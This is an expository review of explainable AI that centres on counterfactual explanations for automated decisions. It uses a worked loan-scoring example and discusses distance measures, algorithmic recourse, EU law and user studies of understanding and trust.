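For a single run, the counterfactual output does seem to be observable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines it as the output that would have resulted from a given intervention with all other external factors held fixed. If a trained model always returns the same output for the same input, it is easy to observe by changing the input and running the model again. For example, entering a debt of 8 for the refused applicant gives a score of 20, which is what the applicant would have scored with that debt. If a model uses random numbers when it runs, the user can hold those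 fixed as well.

Páez's objection applies to the step from a few runs to a general rule, but how weak that step is depends on the experiments. A loan officer who lowers the debt one unit at a time sees the score rise by 2, 2, 8 and 2. The jump suggests that another factor begins to affect the score when the debt falls below 10, and varying employment at debts above and below 10 shows that this factor is employment. The officer now has a tested hypothesis about how the model works, reached much as scientists often reach their theories, and can use it to predict new cases.

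With whole-number incomes up to 100, debts up to 50 and employment up to 40 years, there are 211,191 possible applicants. A computer could score them all quickly, which would remove the need to generalize, but nobody would understand the model by reading the list. Páez's worry is fully justified for photographs and text, where a user can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may not even know which features to vary.

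### From the model to the world

Scientists and lenders often want to know which features affect the outcome itself. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, use small causal systems to show how this differs from which features help to predict it:

| Feature | Helps to predict the outcome | Changing it changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | yes | yes |
| Cause that works only through another feature the model sees | no | yes |
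| Effect of the outcome | yes | no |
| Joint effect of the outcome and another feature | yes | no |
| Shares a cause with the outcome, and the model sees that cause | no | no |

Warning letters about missed payments, for example, would help a model predict default, but a bank couldn't prevent defaults by not sending them. Job training might help people repay by raising their incomes, but information about who had been trained would add nothing to the predictions of a model that already uses income. *CAS* (2026) likewise warns that a feature can be highly predictive as a proxy without being a cause that anyone can act on.

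Flaxman and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much changing each feature in a table would change the outcome, using artificial tables with known causes. On new artificial tables of the same kinds, its estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.99 with the true effects. The lowest figure was for tables with hidden common causes, which are likely to be a problem in real data too. In some systems it is impossible to tell from the data which of two variables causes the other, so the estimates depend on assumptions built into the training.

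Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that all explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He thinks its methods conflict because researchers have neglected the right standard for judging them, which is the true causal model of the system being explained. He offers proofs that this model is sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers to six basic questions about data, models and decisions.

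Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that only the true model gives correct answers to all six, so the proofs establish less than they seem to. And a person with a partly wrong model may still answer the applicant's question correctly. Karimi presents the result as an ideal to approximate, and accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting patterns or biases.

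He is right that "what does this prediction depend on?" is a causal question, but his explanation of why the methods disagree is less convincing. The loan model's causal structure is fully known, because it is the model's formula, yet LIME still gives employment 0 and SHAP gives it −3. Specifying which change to the input is meant resolves the conflict.

People who act on what they learn also need to know how changing one input affects the others in the real world. Suppose the applicant reduces the debt to 8, scores 20, and then takes a new job to raise their income from 30 to 34. The higher income adds 4 points, but starting a new job resets employment to zero and subtracts 6, so the score drops to 18. Changing only the income figure in the program would not have shown this drop.

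In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not show that the model reaches outcomes in the way the world does. A reliable model matches the outcomes in the world, and a faithful explanation matches the model. Oh and Jin allow that such explanations can suggest hypotheses when other evidence supports them. A bank that finds its model relying heavily on debt has some reason to suspect that debt causes default, and could test this by helping a random selection of borrowers pay down their debt.

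## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Someone refused a loan mainly wants to know what would have got it approved, and seldom wants to know everything the prediction depends on. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

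Counterfactual explanations were proposed as a way for companies to explain decisions without revealing how their models work. A person could use the explanation to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. If someone would stop believing p on learning that q is false, then q explains why they believe p, even if q has nothing to do with whether p is true. For example, a person might trust a neighbor only because the neighbor is a Capricorn. Similarly, a counterfactual about a loan describes only what the model responds to.

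### "Rather than" and "even if"

The loan model's score is income − 2 × debt, plus 3 × years employed if debt is below 10. The bank approves applicants who score at least 20. The refused applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 12, and has been employed for 2 years.

| Change to the applicant's figures | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income 44 | 44 − 24 = 20 | approved |
| Debt 8 | 30 − 16 + 6 = 20 | approved |
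| Debt 9 and 3 years employed | 30 − 18 + 9 = 21 | approved |
| 40 years employed | 30 − 24 = 6 | refused |

The first three rows are counterfactual explanations. In each, someone has chosen which of the applicant's own figures to change, whereas a near miss such as Dina is another person who happens to differ from the applicant in some ways.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by naming what made the difference. For example, a bank refused a loan rather than approving it because the applicant's debt was 12 rather than 8. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) uses this form for its counterfactual explanations, such as one that attributes a refusal to a salary of 75,000 "rather than" 85,000.

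The two kinds of explanation are nearly interchangeable when there are only two possible decisions. When there are more, the right explanation depends on which alternative the person has in mind. Suppose the bank also offered a smaller loan to anyone scoring between 10 and 19. A debt of 10 would have got the applicant the smaller loan (30 − 20 = 10). That counterfactual is true, but it doesn't tell the applicant why they didn't get the full amount, if that was their question.

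The last row of the table is a semifactual, a change that would have left the output the same. Even if the applicant had been employed for 40 years, the bank would have refused the loan. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that researchers have no agreed formal definition of semifactuals. Some look for the largest change that leaves the decision the same. This makes sense only for categorical features, because a number such as years of employment could rise without limit. Others look for the smallest set of the applicant's figures that guarantees the decision whatever the other figures are. Here, that set is the income of 30 and the debt of 12.

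### Searching for the nearest change

Many changes would reverse a typical decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. They search for the altered input x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed input, f the model, y′ the output the person wants, and d the distance between x and x′. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The program finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The procedure is much like training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. Because a search can get stuck in a local minimum, the program starts from several random points, and the different answers it finds can serve as a set of explanations.

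Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the original input and a counterfactual by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then adding up the results. The MAD is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median, so a change of 5 counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones also favors counterfactuals that change only a few features.

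The table below gives the distances for the loan applicant under three sets of invented MADs, considering whole numbers only.

| MAD of income, debt and years employed | Income 44 | Debt 8 | Debt 9 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5 and 2 | 1.75 | **0.80** | 1.10 |
| 30, 5 and 2 | **0.47** | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 8, 5 and 8 | 1.75 | 0.80 | **0.73** |

Each of the three changes is the nearest under one set. The applicant and the model are the same in every row, and only the spread of other people's figures differs. That spread is a poor guide to how hard it would be for the applicant to earn more or pay off a debt. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies several easily overlooked assumptions, including this one, that the distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.

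Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distances, the search set race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it proposed an earlier grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. Dividing each input's change by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) gave sensible answers. For example, one black student would have had an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white.

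This answer is evidence that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to those students' predictions. A counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on. "Debt 8" likewise doesn't mention income, although a higher income would also have got the applicant the loan.

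### Plausible, varied and achievable changes

The nearest input with a different output is often a poor explanation. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, observe that it can be as meaningless to people as an adversarial example. Researchers have therefore added further requirements, including these:

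- Plausibility. The altered case should look like real data. An exam candidate with a grade average of 8.4 does not.
- Actionability. The person should be able to make the change. Nobody can become younger or change their ethnicity.
- Feasibility. A path of small steps through cases like those in the data should lead from the original case to the altered one.
- Robustness. The change should still work after realistic changes to the model. If the bank raised its threshold to 21, a debt of 8 would no longer be low enough, but a debt of 9 with 3 years in employment would.
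- Stability. Similar people should get similar explanations.

Most of these requirements are better met by a change larger than the smallest one that works, because a case just over the threshold is the first to fail when the threshold moves. Sokol and colleagues propose using the model's own uncertainty to meet many of the requirements at once. Their method gives priority to altered cases in regions where the classes don't overlap and training data are plentiful. It did well against established methods on tabular data, though they acknowledge that techniques for estimating uncertainty are still underdeveloped.

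Counterfactuals are harder to produce for text, because a program can't raise or lower a word as it can a number. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a passage so that a separate classifier will give it a different label. If the label stays the same, the language model gets feedback and tries again. In a test on news stories with a version of Llama, two earlier methods that rewrite only once changed the label 42% and 53% of the time, while the new method with written feedback changed it 90% of the time. Its rewrites were also less similar to the originals, with a similarity of 0.53 compared with about 0.70 for the earlier methods. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making bigger changes, which tell a reader less about what the classifier responded to. Three people who rated ten examples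 preferred the new method, but that sample is too small to be strong evidence.

### How hard the search is

Artelt and colleagues review what researchers have proved about how hard it is to determine whether a change of at most a given size can alter a model's output. A computer can do this quickly for a single decision tree, for a weighted sum with a threshold, and for models in which each feature can push the output in only one direction. The loan model belongs to the last group. For ordinary neural networks and most combinations of models, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Requiring the change to be plausible can make the problem hard even for a weighted sum.

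Artelt and colleagues prove that finding a change that is nearly the smallest can be as hard as finding the smallest. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds even for a neural network with one hidden layer, and also for sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbor models. The theorems concern Wachter and colleagues' formula, which penalizes both missing the desired output and the size of the change, so part of the difficulty may lie in finding any input that gives that output.

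These are worst cases, and the theorems assume yes-or-no features. Much less is known about continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues accept that quick, imperfect searches often give useful answers, and suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. Checking a proposed counterfactual takes only one run of the model. A bank can therefore be certain that a debt of 8 would have been low enough without knowing whether a smaller change would also have worked. It should not tell applicants that a change is the smallest possible unless it has proved this.

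### Which change gives the reason

Wachter and colleagues' template for a counterfactual explanation begins "Score p was returned because variables V had values". Following it, the bank could truthfully say that it refused the loan because the income was 30, or because the debt was 12. The third change is odder because it suggests that having only 2 years in employment was part of the reason, when employment made no difference at a debt of 12. Requiring changes to be minimal doesn't exclude this change, since neither the lower debt nor the extra year is enough by itself.

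Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, help to sort this out by distinguishing two forms of counterfactual:

- A necessary reason is a part of the person's actual record. If that part had been different in any way, and the rest the same, the decision would have been different.
- A sufficient reason is a set of new values that would have led to a different decision.

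Nearly all existing methods give sufficient reasons for single cases. For example, "Income 44" is a sufficient reason because entering it in the applicant's record turns the refusal into an approval. The record contains no necessary reason. The debt of 12 would be one only if every other debt led to approval, and a debt of 11 doesn't. The same is true of the income and of any combination of the figures. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can give an answer in every case and also guarantee that every answer is such a necessary reason.

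The best answer for the applicant is probably that an income of 30 was too low for a debt of 12. Those two figures together guarantee a refusal, as the semifactual about employment indicates, but neither guarantees it alone. The counterfactuals then describe changes that would have led to approval.

Whoever chooses the counterfactual also chooses which way of getting a loan the applicant learns about. A bank that mentions only income might lead the applicant to look for a better job when paying off some debt would have been easier. *The Hidden Assumptions* compares counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US lenders have long had to give when they refuse credit, and finds that both give decision makers unchecked power. Showing several different counterfactuals reduces this power, but someone still has to select them.

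### Ranges instead of single values

An applicant who is told that a debt of 8 would have been acceptable has to assume that 7 would have been too. That assumption is safe for debt but risky for a feature such as blood pressure, where lower isn't always better. Giving the range as "any debt up to 8" removes the doubt and, if 8 is the true limit, also shows where the decision changes.

Using ranges also makes counterfactuals more like reasons. Suppose the bank recorded debt only as "8 or less" or "more than 8". Changing that entry for the applicant would always reverse the decision, so "more than 8" would be a necessary reason for the refusal. The same would be true of "income below 44". The refusal would then have two necessary reasons, so there would still be no single reason for it.

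A range for one feature is valid only if the other features don't change. If the applicant's income fell to 29, a debt of 8 would give a score of 19, and the bank would refuse the applicant again. A safer explanation gives ranges for all the features together, such as an income of at least 28, a debt of at most 7 and at least 2 years in employment. The lowest score within these limits is 28 − 14 + 6 = 20, so the bank would approve everyone who meets them. However, these limits exclude some people the bank would also approve, such as the applicant with a debt of 8.

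### Changing the form and changing a life

In Wachter and colleagues' definition, all other variables stay constant. This is easy on a form, where a person can replace one number and leave the rest, but in practice changing one thing often changes others. A counterfactual can therefore be true and still be bad advice. For example, a new job raised the applicant's income but reset their years in employment, which took the score back below 20.

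Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that such advice can also demand too much. In their example, a model grants a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. Changing one figure on the form would require a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salaries, a raise also increases the balance. The effect of a raise to $85,000 can be worked out as follows:

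1. Find the part of the balance that the salary doesn't account for: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Keep that part fixed, raise the salary and recalculate the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.
3. Run the model on the new figures: 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A salary of $85,000 is therefore enough. *Causal Explanations and XAI* holds the 2,500 fixed in the same example to get its explanation, "75,000 rather than 85,000".

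Karimi and colleagues also describe a farming team that wants a better rice harvest. A model might predict a larger yield at a higher altitude if nothing else changed. But higher fields are colder, by perhaps 1°C per 100 meters, so moving the paddy uphill might not change the predicted yield.

They prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the promised decision only if the changed features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the set of actions that takes the least effort, instead of the figures closest to the applicant's own that would change the decision, and working out how each action would affect the other features before running the model. The sensible actions for the loan applicant would then depend on facts about jobs and borrowing that the loan model doesn't contain.

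This is the right approach if someone knows those facts. But *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the method needs a causal model, and that learning one from data usually means assuming that no hidden factor influences several features at once, which can be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues had already argued that building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be extremely difficult. Even a perfect causal model couldn't protect the applicant if the bank changed its lending model before they reapplied.

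Wachter and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can help people check their data for mistakes, in which case only the form needs to change. If the applicant really owes 8 and a clerk typed 12, the counterfactual "debt 8" shows that correcting this one entry would reverse the decision. No causal model is necessary, because a typing error in one box doesn't affect the other entries.

### Tests of single values and ranges

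In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested whether counterfactuals help people more when they give ranges instead of single values. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model that used ten features. One group saw no explanations, another saw SHAP contributions, a third saw counterfactuals with single values, and a fourth saw counterfactuals with ranges. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000.

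| Task | Single values, compared with no explanation | Ranges, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price after seeing the prediction and any explanation | no significant difference (p = 0.079) | more accurate |
| Guess the model's prediction for another house | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Choose whether to let the model estimate the price | no significant difference | chose the model more often |
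| Make the same choice with three features hidden | no significant difference | no significant difference |

SHAP contributions made no significant difference to any of these results. Ranges were better than no explanation at two tasks, but the three groups that saw explanations did not differ significantly from one another. Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are superior is therefore too strong, because the study doesn't show that they were better than single values.

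The second task tests understanding of the model most directly, and nobody did better at it, even after 20 rounds of seeing predictions with explanations. The model may have been too complicated to learn in that time. The experiment also couldn't test whether counterfactuals help people get a different decision, which is supposed to be their main strength, because nobody was trying to lower the price of a house.

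### Whether people prefer the nearest change

Researchers usually judge counterfactual methods by computed measures, such as how close the changed input is to the original or how few features change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to choose between two ways of getting it. One option was closer to the original application by the standard measure, while the other was closer when the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it would be to change. People chose the option favoured by the standard measure in about 64% of cases.

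By design, the standard measure and the researchers' guesses about difficulty always favoured different options, so that figure shows only that the standard measure matched people's choices better than the guesses did. Participants' comments showed why the guesses failed. Some would rather have changed their type of employment than borrow less, while others ranked the changes quite differently.

Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, the researchers used 25 choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In the second, 80.2% of the time, people chose the option nearer by their own weights over the one nearer by the standard measure. People also had limits. One said they couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Rounding the figures didn't change people's choices.

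Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a model that first discards any option beyond a person's limits and then picks the nearest of the rest, using that person's weights. It predicted 27 of 32 choices, but these came from the same interviews that inspired it, so it needs testing on new people. The simpler finding that difficulty varies from person to person is better supported, and it suggests asking applicants what they could change before choosing a counterfactual for them.

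Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven standard measures with ratings from 167 people. The 85 counterfactuals concerned poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and people rated qualities such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying each one was. Across all three subjects, the only measure that correlated significantly with the overall ratings (0.31) was one that compares how close the altered case is to its new class and to other classes. The other six, which include nearness and the number of changed features, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

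Combining the measures hardly helped. Most combinations predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average rating every time. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could have missed moderate correlations, but a measure that could replace human judges should have correlated strongly with their ratings.

Some measures were related to the ratings in opposite directions for different topics. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and fuller explanations for obesity. However, they describe a rating scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), so both conclusions should be reversed unless they inverted the scores before the analysis.

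### Counterfactuals in European law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union read the law differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. The court held that people subject to such decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result.

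The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. For credit assessments like this one, the court added that the Austrian judges could find it clear enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

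This supports counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them, and it leaves the Austrian judges to decide whether such information is enough. A single counterfactual might not be enough, because the court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and "debt 8" mentions only one of the three figures in the loan model. An expert appointed by the Austrian judges had asked for much more, including the formula and the ranges within which different values of a feature are treated the same.

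The expert also wanted the woman to be able to check what the company told her. She had good reason to check it, because the company's information indicated that her credit was very good. A true counterfactual would have been easier to check, since the company could have rerun the assessment with the changed figure while a court or regulator watched.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. It calls for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not mention counterfactuals.

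## How a user's understanding of a prediction is measured

In the house price study by Röber and colleagues, counterfactuals with ranges improved people's own estimates but not their guesses about what the model would predict. Whether the ranges helped therefore depends on what kind of help one means. Studies with users mostly measure one or more of these five things:

- Satisfaction: how clear, helpful or complete people say an explanation is. Ratings of how well people feel they understand the model also belong here.
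- Trust: people's attitude toward the program, usually measured by ratings too.
- Appropriate reliance: whether people follow the program's advice when it is right and not when it is wrong.
- Accuracy of the joint decision: how often people give the right final answer when they have the program's help.
- Prediction of the model: how often people can say what the model will do with a new or altered input.

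Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. Someone may distrust a program and still have to use it. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. Most of these had people answer before seeing the program's advice and again afterward, as in the skin cancer study of analogies. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with the program took its advice or would have given that answer anyway. The explanations and other aids improved appropriate reliance in seven of these studies, harmed it in five and had no clear effect in six.

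### How the measures come apart

With the loan model, a user can do well on one measure of understanding and badly on another. The model calculates a score of income − 2 × debt, adds 3 × years employed if debt is below 10, and approves applications that score at least 20.

Suppose the refused applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in employment, gets a friendly letter saying that the debt was too high for the income. The letter is true and easy to follow, and the applicant gives it the highest rating. But when someone asks whether an income of 40 or a debt of 9 would have been enough, the applicant says yes to both. Both answers are wrong, because the scores would have been only 16 and 18. The applicant is satisfied with the explanation but can't predict the model's decisions.

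Trust can fall as understanding grows. One loan officer knows nothing about how the model works but trusts it because nearly everyone it approves repays. A colleague who has read the formula trusts the model less after noticing that someone with ten years in the same job loses 32 points when their debt rises from 9 to 10.

Another officer knows that the largest employer in town is about to close, and so rejects the model's approvals for people who work there. The officer accepts the model's other decisions, and is usually right both to reject and to accept. This reliance is appropriate, but it comes from knowing the town rather than from understanding the model. Someone who knows the model's formula by heart may have no idea which borrowers will repay, and so be unable to tell good advice from bad.

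Joint accuracy is also a poor sign of understanding. If the model is right about 90 of 100 applicants, an officer who accepts every decision without reading it will also be right about 90. A more thoughtful officer who overrules 15 decisions, 5 wrong and 10 right, will be right about only 85.

People can also predict a model's decisions without understanding it. If the bank refuses 80 of every 100 applicants, anyone who always answers "refused" is correct 80% of the time. An officer who believes that approval depends only on income minus twice the debt will make no mistakes as long as every test case has a debt of at least 10. A good test needs cases where the right rule and plausible wrong rules give different results.

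### Why prediction comes closest

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions correctly. If that is right, a prediction test measures understanding fairly directly. The other measures depend heavily on people's feelings or on what they know about the world. But a prediction test covers only the questions that the researchers thought to ask.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of the test and credits the distinction to Hase and Bansal (2020). In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output after a change to that input. For the refused applicant, the person might predict the decision if the debt were changed to 8. Counterfactual simulation is better suited to testing whether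 someone understands a single prediction, because they have to work out what that prediction depended on.

Researchers also need to know how well people would do without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's own explanation, and measures the improvement. An explanation left on screen during the test can reveal the answer, as the distances shown with Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues' analogies may have done.

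### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002 with devices such as zippers, locks and helicopters. People rated their understanding highly, tried to explain in writing, step by step, how each device worked, and then lowered their ratings. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

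In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how well 200 people felt they understood a program with how well they could predict its labels. Each participant saw curves with one region highlighted and predicted whether the program would label each curve A or B. The program labeled a curve A if a certain bump was a peak and B if it was a valley, but the curves had many other bumps of about the same size. Participants learned the right answer after each of the first 20 curves. The last 20 were the test, and participants got no answers for those.

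The researchers generated the curves and labels themselves instead of using a real model, so they knew the rule and could control how accurate the highlighting was. In one group the highlighting covered the whole relevant bump, and in the others they shifted it to cover only part.

| Share of highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who named the right rule |
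|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People who saw the worst highlighting predicted little better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the program worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlighting. Across all the groups, people's ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of at most 0.24 with correct predictions. The correlation was somewhat higher with fully correct highlighting, but only among people who predicted well, so the ratings were least informative for people who hadn't understood.

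Studies that collect only ratings are hard to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts produced by explanation methods, with and without an added explanation written by a language model. The added text raised their trust and their ratings of their own understanding. This is good evidence that people liked the text, but they might not have predicted the model's outputs any better with it.

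Baer and colleagues also found that people who predict well can't always explain how. Of the people shown fully correct highlighting, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Twelve of them named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The eleven who didn't name the right rule may have had the kind of tacit understanding that Lipton described, or they may have learned a trick for using the highlighting. Altered curves could help separate these possibilities. Someone who responds to the peak itself should change their answer when researchers turn it into a valley and leave the rest of the curve unchanged.

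### Reading too much into an explanation

Users make some mistaken predictions because they draw inferences that seem natural but that the explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), several participants saw that a feature had contributed negatively to a decision and concluded that its value was too low and should go up. Others made the reverse inference, concluding that a feature had counted against the applicant because a counterfactual showed that it had to increase to change the decision.

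The loan model shows why this can be wrong. Someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 scores 10, and would need an income of 60 for approval. But compared with a reference applicant whose income is 40, this person's income contributed +10, which helped but wasn't enough. Participants also assumed that what they saw for one applicant would hold for others, which is false for employment in the loan model. A few well-chosen what-if questions would reveal these mistakes, unlike a satisfaction questionnaire.

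### "Because" and "if only"

Counterfactuals differ from ordinary causal statements partly because they make people think about both an imagined situation and the real one. In an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne (2026) describes in *Imaginative Thought*, people heard that if there had been roses in a shop, there would have been lilies. Within a few hundred milliseconds, their eyes moved from a picture of roses and lilies to the same picture crossed out, and they kept looking back and forth between the two. When the sentence was "if there are roses then there are lilies", they looked mainly at the picture that was not crossed out.

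People can also mention different parts of the same event depending on which kind of statement they complete. In another experiment, someone chooses one of two sealed envelopes, finds a hard multiplication problem inside and fails to solve it in 30 seconds. People who completed "it wouldn't have happened if…" mostly mentioned choosing the other envelope, which was under the person's control. Those who completed "it happened because…" mentioned things like the time limit or the lack of pen and paper just as often. Researchers who ask users to explain a model's decision in their own words should therefore expect the answers to depend on how they phrase the question.

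Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested whether the extra possibility makes counterfactuals more useful. An app judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants saw 16 of its decisions, each with either a counterfactual ("would have been over the limit, if she had drunk more units") or a matching causal statement ("was under the limit, because she drank few units"). They then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new people, without explanations. Other participants saw the same cases presented as decisions about the safety of unfamiliar chemicals.

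The 177 participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements, but predicted the app's outputs equally well with either. They were correct about 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Byrne's 2026 review reports that in other studies, too, people tend to prefer counterfactuals, which improve their predictions compared with no explanation but no more than causal statements do.

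In a second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves, and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time counterfactuals led to slightly more correct decisions overall. They helped more when the app had predicted that the activity was safe, but causal statements helped more when it had predicted that the activity was unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn more from whichever statement mentions the danger, which would mean that the outcome mentioned matters more than whether the statement uses "if" or "because".

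Two further experiments reversed all of the app's decisions, so it was always wrong. People then matched its decisions less often for alcohol than for chemicals. They probably relied on what they already knew about drinking, which had helped while the app was right. So the 66% in the first experiment partly measures knowledge of alcohol, and may be a weaker measure of how well people understood the app than it seems.

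Counterfactuals can also persuade people without improving their decisions. Byrne describes experiments in which people chose between two programs to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. When an AI system recommended the option they had rejected, about a fifth to a quarter of people switched. When it added that outcomes in earlier cases would have been worse with their original choice, a third to nearly half switched. A matching causal statement had no such effect. Since the two programs save the same number of people on average, the extra switching shows that people relied on the AI more, but not that they relied on it more appropriately.

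### Comparing kinds of method on one task

The results of early comparisons depended on the measure. In 2019 Cai and colleagues studied a program that guesses what people are drawing. One kind of explanation showed typical drawings of the intended object. Someone who had tried to draw an avocado, for example, saw drawings from which the system had learned what an avocado looks like, according to Microsoft's description. Another kind showed similar drawings of other objects. The second kind was better at revealing the program's limitations, which is useful even if it doesn't make people like the program more.

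Results for reliance were mixed too. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on a program whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance. In 2022 *GANterfactual* reported that people without medical training were more satisfied with altered images that would have changed a program's decision than with heat maps from two other methods. Greater satisfaction doesn't by itself show that the altered images taught people more.

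Preferences also depend on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations of a smart home's behaviour, such as why a lamp had switched itself on. The participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix the problem.

The larger comparisons from 2026 tested what people could do. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) described a neural network's general behavior to 340 people using weights for each feature, a decision tree, or both. One network judged wine quality and the other judged whether mushrooms were edible, each from six features. Weights helped people more for wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree's rules helped more for mushrooms, where they didn't. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether weights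 or rules help people more.

Participants predicted the network's outputs and also tried to change one feature so that the output would flip. They did worse at flipping it, which requires working backward from the desired result, so someone who can predict a refusal may still not know how to avoid one. People also found decision trees harder to remember than to read, and predicted less accurately once the tree was no longer shown, which a test that kept the explanation on the screen would not have revealed.

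Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, combined examples with changed inputs, borrowing a technique from real estate valuation. An appraiser starts from the price of a similar house and adjusts it for each difference. The researchers compared several versions of this, which work as follows for Dina, the approved borrower with an income of 30, a debt of 9 and 3 years in employment:

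- Example alone. The user sees that Dina scored 21.
- Linear adjustments. Near Dina's figures, a year of employment is worth 3 points and a unit of debt costs 2. The refused applicant has one year less and owes 3 more, so the estimate is 21 − 3 − 6 = 12.
- Step-by-step adjustments that follow the model. With one year less, Dina would score 18. With a debt of 12 as well, she would score 6, because employment would stop counting. This is the applicant's actual score.

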